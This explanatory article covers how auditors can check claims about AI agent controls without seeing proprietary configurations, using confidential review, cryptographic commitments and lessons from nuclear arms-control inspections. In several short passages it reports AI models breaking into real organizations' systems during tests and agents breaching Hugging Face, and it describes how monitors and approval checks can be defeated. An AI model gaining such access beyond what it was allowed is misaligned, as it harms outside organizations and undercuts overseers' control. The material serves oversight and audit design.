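# Verifying AI Agent Deployment Claims Without Disclosing Proprietary Configurations

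## What a developer claims about an agent, and what it keeps secret

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that acts as well as producing text. It can search, fill in forms, run code, send messages and spend money. Companies that deploy agents make claims about how they control them, for example that a person approves large payments or that every action is logged. Customers and regulators have reason to check these claims, but developers have reason to keep the underlying details private. Methods that try to satisfy both sides draw on financial auditing, cryptography, computer hardware and nuclear arms control. They range from confidential review by a human expert to mathematical proofs that reveal nothing except that a statement is true.

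### What makes up an agent

Definitions of "agent" differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, required a system to meet four criteria. It had to work with little human oversight, pursue high-level goals by breaking them into steps, change things in its surroundings as well as talk about them, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, the second criterion meant making at least three tool calls on its own (a tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a web search or a payment).

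The same model can power a harmless assistant or a system with access to a company credit card. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) therefore distinguishes the trained model from the agent, which adds a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a persona and a set of tools. It also distinguishes both from the running process, since one agent may run as thousands of simultaneous copies.

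An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it is deployed: the model version, the prompts, the tools, the permissions that set which accounts and data those tools can reach, the rules for which actions need a person's approval, the monitors that screen actions, and the logging. A deployment claim is a developer's statement that a configuration, or the system running it, meets a stated requirement. The auditor is whoever checks the claim, whether a private firm, a regulator or a treaty inspector.

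### An invented purchasing agent

Consider an invented example. A developer sells a purchasing agent to mid-sized companies. An employee asks for toner or a replacement laptop, and the agent searches suppliers' catalogues, compares quotes, places the order and pays. The developer makes three claims about it:

1. No payment above $500 goes through without a person's approval.
2. The agent can call only the tools on a fixed list.
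3. A named monitor, OrderWatch, screens and logs every action.

Behind the claims is a configuration file, also invented:

```yaml
agent: purchasing-agent
model: vendor-model-4.2
system_prompt: prompts/buyer-v17.txt
tools: [search_catalogue, compare_quotes, place_order, pay_invoice]
approval:
  required_above_usd: 350
  approver: finance_manager
monitor:
  name: OrderWatch
  screens: all_actions
  block_above_score: 0.82
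  if_monitor_fails: halt
logging: all_actions
```

The file sets the approval threshold at $350, stricter than the $500 in the claim, and the developer does not publicize the difference. OrderWatch gives each action a risk score and blocks anything above 0.82. The prompt file, now in its seventeenth version, holds the developer's negotiating instructions and each customer's price ceilings.

Developers' claims about their agents are less precise than they look. For example, "No payment above $500" doesn't specify whether the agent may split a $900 order into three payments of $300. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. The auditor must be able to obtain those records, and the claim must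 name who writes them. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable by this standard because it specifies none of the four.

Claim 1 could pass it if worded like this: under version 3 of the approval policy, every payment above $500 that the agent made in March, counting same-day payments to one supplier as a single payment, had a finance manager's prior approval for that amount and that payee. This is narrower than the slogan, but an auditor can determine whether it is true from the bank's payment record and the approval server's log. One payment without a matching approval refutes it. This wording also reveals almost nothing about the prompt, the $350 or OrderWatch.

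### Why developers withhold the details

Some of the configuration has commercial value. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit, because system prompts and other parts of the implementation are proprietary. Industry practice fits that view, since Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of their 30 agents were fully closed source at the product level. In the purchasing example, the prompt is the result of seventeen rounds of tuning, and a fuller tool list, with one entry per supplier, would show a competitor which suppliers the developer has connected.

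Disclosure can also help attackers. A fraudster who knows about the $350 threshold will send invoices for $349. One who has a copy of OrderWatch can test fake orders in private until one scores 0.81. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their own scheme has a version of this problem. It requires the guardrail (a filter on what the agent does or writes) to be open source, so a dishonest developer can study the filter and craft inputs that defeat it.

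The security argument has limits, though. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security organisation, warns that attackers can use what they find in a leaked prompt, but advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. If the purchasing agent stays under $500 only because of a hidden instruction in its prompt, the developer is using secrecy to make up for a weak control. Developers have a stronger reason to keep exact thresholds and monitor scores confidential, since these help an attacker even when the control itself is sound.

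The developer also has no right to disclose information that belongs to its customers, such as price ceilings, employees' names and order histories. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) notes that large deployments often need systematic logging and audit, frequently to comply with regulation, but that other rules may require complete confidentiality for user data.

### Why the developer's word is not enough

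The invented agent resembles a real shopping app, Nate, whose founder, Albert Saniger, was charged by US prosecutors in April 2025 with defrauding investors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human intervention, apart from some edge cases. The indictment alleges that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center placed orders by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million. These are allegations, and the announcement stresses that he is presumed innocent. The alleged cover story matters most for auditing. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the automation rate and told people that the data was a "trade secret", the same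 words an honest developer would have used to protect a real secret.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The orders settle allegations that the firms deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

Public documentation is often incomplete. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the record, and the developers of four agents sent substantive comments. An empty entry gives outsiders nothing to check, but it does not mean that a control is missing, because the researchers read documents and did not test the products.

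### Four questions inside one claim

The claim about payments above $500 sounds like one statement. An auditor has to answer four separate questions about it:

1. Does the configuration file meet the requirement?
2. Is that file the one actually running?
3. Do the controls work in practice?
4. Has the developer declared every agent it runs?

Reading the file answers only the question about the requirement. The threshold is $350, which is below $500, so the file passes. Zhao describes a similar case, an invented firm whose document agent may send email only with a person's approval. An auditor who has only the configuration can establish that the agent has an approval step and that it could email any domain. The auditor cannot tell whether every email in March was approved, because a configuration contains no record of what the agent sent.

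A file can also differ from the running system when nobody intends to deceive. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a mismatch. The prompt in a set of hacking exercises told Claude models that they had no internet access, but only the network settings could enforce that restriction. Through a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, the machines were online, and neither company knew. In three incidents the models broke into real organizations' systems, apparently believing, at least at first, that these were part of the exercise. The earliest incident dated from April 2026, and Anthropic found it in late July, in a review of 141,006 test runs. These were tests rather than a commercial deployment, and they ran without some of the usual safeguards. Still, an auditor who read the prompt or interviewed the staff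 in May would have wrongly concluded that the models had no internet access.

Even if the right file is running, the approval rule depends on a person reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic cited the figure to support replacing those prompts with an automated check. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. It is consistent, though, with what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" without paying close attention. If a finance manager approves purchases this way, claim 1 is still literally true but provides very little protection.

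Monitors have the same problem. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open-source safety filter, on a set of conversations, and it caught 54% of the unsafe ones. A monitor with that detection rate could screen every action, as claim 3 states, and still miss almost half of the unsafe ones.

Finally, there may be a second, undeclared purchasing agent, perhaps a forgotten pilot, with a company card and no approval rule. Inspecting the declared agent's file will not reveal it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes that an audit begin with a signed inventory of agents, tools and credentials, which the auditor compares with systems that keep their own records, such as the service that issues logins. The comparison works best when each agent has its own login. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures suggesting that this is uncommon, with 21.9% of organizations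 treating agents as separate identities and 45.6% running them on shared keys.

### Soundness, completeness and secrecy

Whatever question the auditor is asking, three properties describe how good the checking procedure is. Soundness means that the procedure rejects a false claim with high probability, even if the developer cheats. Completeness means that it accepts a true claim with high probability. Secrecy means that the auditor learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. In symbols, with ε and δ as small error rates that the parties agree on beforehand:

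- Soundness: if the claim is false, then P(accept) ≤ ε, whatever the developer does.
- Completeness: if the claim is true and the developer follows the procedure, then P(accept) ≥ 1 − δ.

Accountants use "completeness" differently, to mean that records leave nothing out. "Full coverage" is a safer term for a declaration that includes every deployed agent.

Achieving all three properties together is hard, though any two are easy if you give up the third. An auditor who passes every developer achieves completeness and perfect secrecy but not soundness. An auditor who rejects every developer achieves soundness and secrecy but not completeness, because honest developers fail too. An auditor who reads every file and log can achieve soundness and completeness, but not secrecy.

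Soundness is hard to achieve for claim 1 because the claim covers every payment. Suppose the agent made 10,000 payments above $500, and the auditor draws 300 at random and checks each for an approval. If 1% of the payments lacked approval, the chance of drawing 300 approved payments would be about 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, so the auditor would detect the problem about 95% of the time. If only one payment lacked approval, the claim would still be false, but the auditor would detect it only 3% of the time. Both figures assume that the list of payments is complete and that the developer did not influence the draw. If either assumption fails, the figures no longer hold, which is why the definition of soundness covers developers who cheat.

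Secrecy can fail gradually. When the purchasing agent passes, the auditor learns that its threshold is no higher than $500, which is not a breach because it follows from the claim. But if the auditor can go on to ask whether the threshold is above $250, then whether it is above $375, and so on, each answer halves the range, and nine answers reveal the threshold to the dollar. A check that returns only "yes" or "no" therefore still needs a limit on which questions the auditor may ask, and how many.

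### The same problem in nuclear arms control

Arms inspectors faced this problem long before software auditors did. US–Russian treaties limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could verify those limits by checking missile silos, submarines and bombers, without examining a warhead. For warheads in storage or headed for dismantlement, however, inspectors must establish that the object in the container is a genuine warhead. The radiation measurements that would confirm this would also reveal the warhead's classified design.

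*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed a way around this problem. Its requirements for any inspection system include soundness, completeness and two kinds of confidence in the equipment, one for each side.

Host certification is the inspected party's assurance that the equipment leaks no secrets. For the purchasing agent, the equipment might be a small program from the auditor that reads the configuration file and prints "pass" or "fail". The developer has to make sure that the program does not send the prompt over the network or leak secrets through a subtler channel, such as timing. For example, a program could disclose the threshold by waiting 350 milliseconds before printing "pass".

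Inspector authentication assures the auditor that the equipment is genuine and reports real results. The program runs on the developer's machine, so the developer could replace it with one that prints "pass" whatever the file contains. Warhead inspectors have the same worry, since the host will most likely hold the instrument before it is used.

Letting the auditor examine the machine more freely may expose more of the developer's secrets, but tighter control by the developer leaves more room for tampering. Simple equipment helps both sides, and Glaser and colleagues regard complexity as a main weakness of earlier inspection designs. For software, some processors can sign a statement of which code they have loaded, which helps address the auditor's concern about tampering.

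The attribute check, one method used in arms control, tests whether an item has agreed properties. In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the properties were the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on the mix of isotopes. For the purchasing agent, they might be an approval threshold of at most $500, no tool outside the permitted four, and OrderWatch switched on for all actions. The auditor does not need to see an approved original. The weakness, as Glaser and colleagues point out for warheads, is that the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating the check will miss. A developer could change `if_monitor_fails: halt` to `continue`, let OrderWatch crash on busy days, and still pass every time.

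A template check tests whether an item matches a reference already accepted as good. An auditor might read one full configuration under a confidentiality agreement, approve it, and afterwards test only whether the deployed configuration is the same. This test would detect the altered line about monitor failure, but it would also fail over a corrected typo in the prompt. With seventeen versions so far, that would mean many failed checks or many new reviews. Unlike warhead comparisons, which allow for manufacturing tolerances, an exact file comparison fails on any difference. Any flaw the first review misses will also pass every later check against that template.

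### Hash functions and digital signatures

The software methods use two cryptographic tools for much of their routine work. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a 350 in the file to 351 gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, or to compute an unknown file from its hash alone.

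A template check on software can therefore compare two short strings instead of two confidential files. Similarly, in Zhao's example, the firm's mail server hashes each attachment it delivers, and the auditor compares that hash with the one a person approved, without needing to read the document.

A plain hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. An auditor who knew every line of the purchasing agent's file except the threshold could hash 501 versions of the file, one for each whole-dollar threshold from $0 to $500, and see which hash matched. To hide the threshold, the developer has to add a secret random value to the file before hashing it.

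A digital signature shows who vouched for a piece of data. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the data was changed after signing. Of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which lets a site confirm where a request came from.

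If the purchasing agent's developer signs a hash of the agent's configuration on 1 March, it cannot easily pass off a different file as the original in April. The auditor can also sign the checking program, so both sides can recognise the agreed version. However, a signature does not make the signed statement true, since the developer could sign a flawless file that no machine has ever run.

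## Confidential review by an outside auditor

In a confidential review, a trusted outside auditor examines the developer's proprietary configuration, decides whether the claim is true, and reports the decision without disclosing the configuration. Accountants and security assessors already work this way, and the method needs no new cryptography. The drawback is that customers and regulators have to rely on the auditor's word because they cannot inspect the configuration themselves.

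### How a review proceeds

Before the review starts, the developer and the auditor agree on its scope. For the purchasing agent, they would settle the exact wording of the three claims, the period covered (such as March), the systems the auditor may look at and the records used to check each claim. A narrow scope can make a false claim look true. If the auditor may read the configuration file as it stands on 31 March but not its history, the auditor could confirm the $350 threshold without learning that an engineer had raised it to $5,000 for a week mid-month. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside the scope. Desai's firm sells such assessments, so Desai knows the field but also has a commercial interest in it.

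The developer and auditor then sign a confidentiality agreement that sets what the auditor may see, copy and repeat. The agreement also helps protect the developer's trade-secret claim, because US and EU law treat information as a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that handed over its prompt without conditions could weaken that claim. Even a strict agreement can't prevent every disclosure. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade-secret law. This immunity matters in a case like Nate's, where secrecy was allegedly part of the fraud.

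A cautious developer won't let a copy of the prompt leave the building. Instead, it gives the auditor a few hours in a room with an offline laptop to read the configuration file and the seventeenth version of the prompt. The developer blacks out the customers' price ceilings because none of the three claims depends on them. The auditor then has to find out whether the live server is using this file. The usual way would be to sit beside an engineer who opens the server and displays what it has loaded. This is better evidence than a printout, but the engineer still chooses the server and controls the screen.

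Testing is a more direct check on whether the controls work. The auditor could submit an order for $499 and another for $501, then try a $900 order in three parts. The auditor could also ask the agent to use a tool that is not on the list, or switch off OrderWatch and see whether the agent stops. For claim 1, the auditor would also sample payments from the bank's record and look for the matching approvals. The test orders show how one machine behaved on one day, while the payment sample covers the month, subject to sampling error.

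Finally, the auditor drafts a report, and the developer marks the passages it wants to remove. Replacing the exact approval threshold with "no higher than $500" makes no difference to a reader who only wants claim 1 checked. But removing a finding that the finance manager approved 40 orders in two minutes would defeat the purpose of the audit. The agreement should therefore leave the auditor free to state publicly that a deletion changes the meaning of the report. Desai similarly asks that evaluators be free to report unfavourable findings and that their reports set out what they examined and what they left out.

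### A laboratory under review

In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 conducted under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's staff could read the model's reasoning traces, the text GPT-5 produces before it answers, which ordinary users don't see in full. OpenAI also gave METR answers to a checklist of assertions about the model and its training, some of which were relevant to how reliable the traces were.

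METR had no independent way to check those answers, and its conclusions depended partly on them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication, a condition that METR disclosed. The report gave readers reason to believe more than they would have on OpenAI's word alone, but they still had to trust OpenAI's answers and METR's judgment that the approval process had not distorted the report. The evaluation covered what a model can do. A review of the purchasing agent would need more access to live systems, because claims about permissions concern a particular deployment.

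### What current rules require

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. None of these articles sets a spending limit or requires a developer to publish a tool list. An agent that orders toner probably falls outside the high-risk category. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

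Where the Act does apply, market surveillance authorities can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets behind it under Article 74. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires the authorities, and private certification bodies working under the Act, to protect trade secrets. They may request only the data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Officials could learn a good deal about approval rules from the technical documentation, which has to cover human oversight. But most providers of high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses assess their own compliance, so the Act seldom requires them to hire an outside auditor.

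California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires AI developers to publish information. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report how far they involved third-party evaluators, though the law does not require them to involve any. A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

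That last duty means a later investigator will have something to examine, but it doesn't give an auditor the right to read it now. SB 53 also doesn't regulate ordinary agent permissions, since it addresses harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A company that rents a model and builds a purchasing agent on it would normally have no duties under the law.

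The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to requiring an outside audit, but it is voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report from that month in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

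The minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on the last day of December could spend a month without a finished standard to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Desai complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing the accord.

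The accord's closest provision to a rule on agents is that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An auditor could reasonably read that as covering tool permissions and network access. But the four layers do not include an approval rule for payments, a fixed tool list or a log of every action, so a signatory could pass its audit without anyone examining claims like those made about the purchasing agent.

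### Managed access in the UK–Norway exercises

Nuclear inspectors need a stricter version of the reading room, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from showing warhead designs to states without nuclear weapons. In this version, called managed access, the host lets outsiders into a sensitive site under an agreed procedure that limits what they can see and do. Britain and Norway practised it in three exercises between 2008 and 2010.

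The first two took place in Norway, and *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative* (2010) describes them in full. The countries swapped roles. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the nuclear-armed host "Torland", and Britain played the inspecting state "Luvania". VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that specialises in verification, observed. Under an invented treaty, Torland had announced that it would dismantle its ten remaining "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

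During the main visit, in June 2009, the hosts checked the inspectors' identities, collected their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. Escorts followed them through the high-security area. The hosts covered objects that might reveal sensitive information, including dismantlement tools, and marked zones to keep the inspectors away from other objects. The inspectors took notes on numbered pads that the hosts issued at the entrance, collected at the exit and checked for sensitive information. Host staff supplied the instruments and made the measurements while the inspectors watched.

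The inspectors took steps to guard against deception. They swept rooms for hidden radioactive material and had seals placed on the rooms and containers. They added glitter in glue to each seal and photographed its random pattern so that they would notice a substitute. They also used a measuring device that showed only a green or a red light. At the end, they reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the declared process with no break in custody. Torland was satisfied that it had given away no secrets.

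But none of the measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. The UK-Norway Initiative called this the initialisation problem. Similarly, an auditor of the purchasing agent can track a declared file carefully and still struggle to establish that it is the one that governs the customers' orders.

The exercise also exposed smaller gaps. Some seals peeled off painted walls. The inspectors could not seal the shrouded tools because the hosts needed to use them, and an unsealed shroud might hide a container for smuggling material out. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host staff, so some of them could have taken measurements unsupervised. Each side therefore had opportunities to cheat, even though both teams had instructions to cooperate.

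The UK-Norway Initiative's follow-up paper of the same title describes a December 2010 visit to a mock storage building at a British weapons site, for which the planners removed that instruction. Britain was now the host and Norway the inspector. The planners told the host team to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. The hosts refused to provide building plans or discuss how the weapon container was made. They allowed four inspectors in at a time, for 75 minutes. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered only the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, and changing into protective clothing used up much of the visit.

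The inspectors saw the container but could not work out how someone might divert material, and they had little confidence in their results. The hosts let them draw two sets of seals at random from a batch the hosts had supplied, one to take away and test to destruction and the other to use on the container. If the hosts had tampered with many of the seals, the test set would probably have revealed it. However, both sides lost sight of the second set for a time on the way to the container, so someone could have swapped the seals.

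A cooperative host clearly made a difference, but three exercises between friendly countries, with different tasks and teams, can't show how much. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) concludes that inspectors should not depend on the host's goodwill. Only agreed and unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk that one party changes its behaviour. Before a software audit, the two sides should therefore write down which files count as "the configuration", who types the commands and whether security checks count towards the auditor's time.

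### What the auditor's word depends on

Controlling notes and using metal detectors to find cameras does not stop an auditor from remembering OrderWatch's 0.82 cut-off. If the auditor reviews a competitor's purchasing agent in May, some of what they learned in March may unintentionally shape their advice. Contracts can forbid auditors to work for competitors for a time, but this reduces the supply of auditors in a field with few qualified people.

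Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined, as with repeated questions about the threshold. One possible remedy, from the lessons of the 2009 exercise, is for the host to agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen the whole list. A developer could do the same with an auditor's questions.

Independence is difficult because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who helped design the approval rule also has an interest in finding that it works. Desai's remedies are to disclose commercial relationships before the work begins, define the criteria and have outsiders review the auditor's own quality. Personal contact can also affect independence. In the 2009 exercise, the two teams grew friendlier over the week, which helped build trust, but the UK-Norway Initiative warned that inspectors must stay professionally detached.

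Qualified auditors are scarce because the job combines two kinds of work. People who know how to attack a model may never have tested a company's approval records, and accountants may not know how to make an agent misbehave. The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, have tried to combine the two skills in a joint offering. As Desai describes it, the offering pairs SOC 2 examinations, the accountants' established review of a service company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of agents. Quarterly testing is infrequent for an agent whose prompt has already gone through seventeen versions.

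The developer's honesty is the weakest assumption, because even a discreet, skilled and independent auditor works from what the developer provides. The developer can show a tidy test server or fail to mention a second agent. The auditor may also not think to request documents that would change their mind. Duball relays a New York Times report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An auditor who received only the written security policy would have missed those concerns. Staff interviews, unannounced visits and records from outsiders such as the customer's bank make selective disclosure harder but don't rule it out.

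### Courts at home, and rivals without one

Within one country, confidential review can deter false claims without catching every one. If a developer gains G from a false claim and loses F when someone exposes it, which happens with probability p, then the developer should expect to lose by lying whenever p × F is greater than G. The review raises p. Courts impose F, and they can act years later, with powers no private auditor has to compel testimony and seize records. A developer can also sue the auditor over a leak, and customers may be able to sue over a negligent report.

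The penalties vary widely. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, including certain false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for misleading the authorities. A $1 million fine would not deter a lie worth $40 million, roughly what Nate's founder raised, even if exposure were certain, but the prospect of prison might. A competent review backed by fraud law seems enough for most buyers of the purchasing agent, since the likely harm is an unapproved payment and the customer has a contract to enforce. It is less satisfactory where the damage would be irreversible, because courts mostly act after the event.

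Between rival states, the argument fails at F. A government that catches a foreign inspector stealing a design can expel the inspector, but no court will stop the other state from using the design. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that under a possible US–China agreement to declare large AI training runs, access that gives one side assurance would also expose the other side's secrets. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to restrict access. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows.

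Daley cites the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive inspection. For AI, Daley concludes that "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture." The inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Human review can meet that standard for notes and files, but the inspected party can't verify what a reviewer remembers.

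The 2009 exercise went well without a court, but its hosts were guarding a cobalt source in a mock facility, and the inspectors came from a friendly country. Confidence fell a year later when the planners merely asked the host team to behave more like a real one. For sensitive tests of a monitoring system's weaknesses, Daley proposes a human panel, either security-cleared or jointly trusted, that would keep its methods secret and publish its conclusions with their uncertainty. He concedes that the panel would give no shared assurance unless the parties trusted it to guard their information and describe the remaining doubts fairly.

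## Committing to a configuration before it is inspected

A developer cannot undo showing an auditor a prompt, so a cautious developer will wait to disclose its configuration until both sides agree on who reads which parts and how. The auditor may worry that the configuration will change in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. The developer gives the auditor a short string that fixes the whole configuration now and reveals none of it. When the developer later discloses all or part of the configuration, the auditor can check that it matches what was committed.

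### The basic scheme

The developer takes the configuration m, draws a long random value r, and puts both through a hash function H:

C = H(m, r)

The developer sends the commitment C to the auditor and keeps m and r to itself. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, C is 256 bits long however large the file is. To open the commitment, the developer gives m and r to the auditor, who hashes them and compares the result with C.

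A sound commitment has two properties:

- Hiding: nobody can learn anything about m from C alone.
- Binding: the developer cannot find a different file m′, with any random value r′, for which H(m′, r′) = C.

Breaking either one is computationally impractical rather than strictly impossible. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, report that for a hash of n bits, brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts to find two inputs with the same hash and about 2^n to find an input for a given hash. At 256 bits, even the easier task takes about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

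A dishonest developer needs only the easier task. Before committing, it would look for two files with the same hash, one with a $350 threshold for the auditor and one with a $5,000 threshold for the server. Researchers have built two such PDF documents for SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues point out that cryptographers had expected that result for years, so users had time to switch. They also suggest combining two hash functions so that the commitment stays sound if either function does. Each side could then pick a function it trusts.

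### Why the random value has to be there

If the configuration consisted of 20 on/off permissions, there would be only 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible files. If the developer published H(m) without a random value, anyone could hash all of them and find the match, as with the 501 possible thresholds between $0 and $500. In 2012, Ed Felten, a co-author of the escrow paper who was then chief technologist at the FTC, pointed out that the same guessing recovers hashed US Social Security numbers, of which there are about a billion.

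A random 128-bit value r prevents this guessing, because an attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ values of r for each candidate file. The protection lasts only while r stays secret. Felten first called the extra value a "salt", but the security researcher Dan Kaminsky objected in the comments that password systems store salts in the open next to the hash. An attacker who can read the salt can include it in each of the billion guesses. Felten agreed that he should have used another word.

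The developer also needs a new r for every commitment. If it reused one in March and April, the auditor could infer from identical strings that the configuration had not changed.

### Opening one part of the file

Opening C reveals the whole file, prompt included. To open one part at a time, the developer can build the commitment as a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. It splits the purchasing agent's configuration into four parts, the leaves, and hashes each with its own random value. It then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

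```
                 root = H(h12, h34)
                /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /         \            /         \
      h1          h2          h3          h4
   model and     tool      approval   monitor and
    prompt       list        rule       logging
```

The auditor receives only the root. Suppose it later wants to check claim 2, that the agent can call only the tools on a fixed list. The developer reveals the tool list and its random value r2, along with two hashes, h1 and h34. The auditor then works upwards:

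1. Compute h2 = H(tool list, r2).
2. Compute h12 = H(h1, h2).
3. Compute H(h12, h34) and compare it with the root.

If the last value matches, this is the list the developer committed to. The auditor has seen four tool names and two strings that reveal nothing about the prompt, the approval rule or OrderWatch. Doubling the number of leaves adds only one hash to an opening, so a tree with a million leaves needs 20 hashes.

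Each leaf should have its own random value because opening a leaf discloses the value used in it. If all four leaves shared one r, an auditor who had opened the monitor settings would have r and h3, and could try approval thresholds until one produced h3. The parties should also agree in advance which setting belongs in which leaf. Otherwise the developer could include two approval rules, one for $350 and one for $5,000, and open whichever one supported its claim.

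The developer cannot open only part of a leaf. To support claim 1, the developer has to show the approval rule, so the auditor learns that the threshold is $350 when it would have been enough to know that it is no higher than $500. To avoid revealing the exact threshold, the developer needs to give a zero-knowledge proof about the unopened leaf.

Developers can use an existing file format for this. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard from November 2025, covers signed files in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The issuer replaces each confidential field with a hash of a random value, the field's name and its content, and signs the result. Whoever holds the file can then release chosen fields without invalidating the signature. The standard uses a flat list of hashes instead of a tree.

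A flat list reveals how many fields there are. If the purchasing agent's full tool list has one entry per supplier, a reader could count the suppliers. Fett and colleagues therefore allow decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that match no field. Decoys are a poor fit for claim 2. Under the standard, nobody receives the data needed to open them, so the auditor cannot tell a decoy from the hash of a fifth tool that the developer is hiding. Proper commitments to the word "empty" are a better filler because the developer can open them on request.

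### A declaration for North Korea

Philippe and colleagues used fillers of that kind to solve a harder problem, in which the list itself is secret. Under US plans for denuclearization, North Korea was to begin by declaring the location, type and status of all its nuclear weapons, along with the sites that made and stored them. If the talks then collapsed, the US would have a list of targets. The researchers' escrow lets North Korea commit to the complete declaration at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progress.

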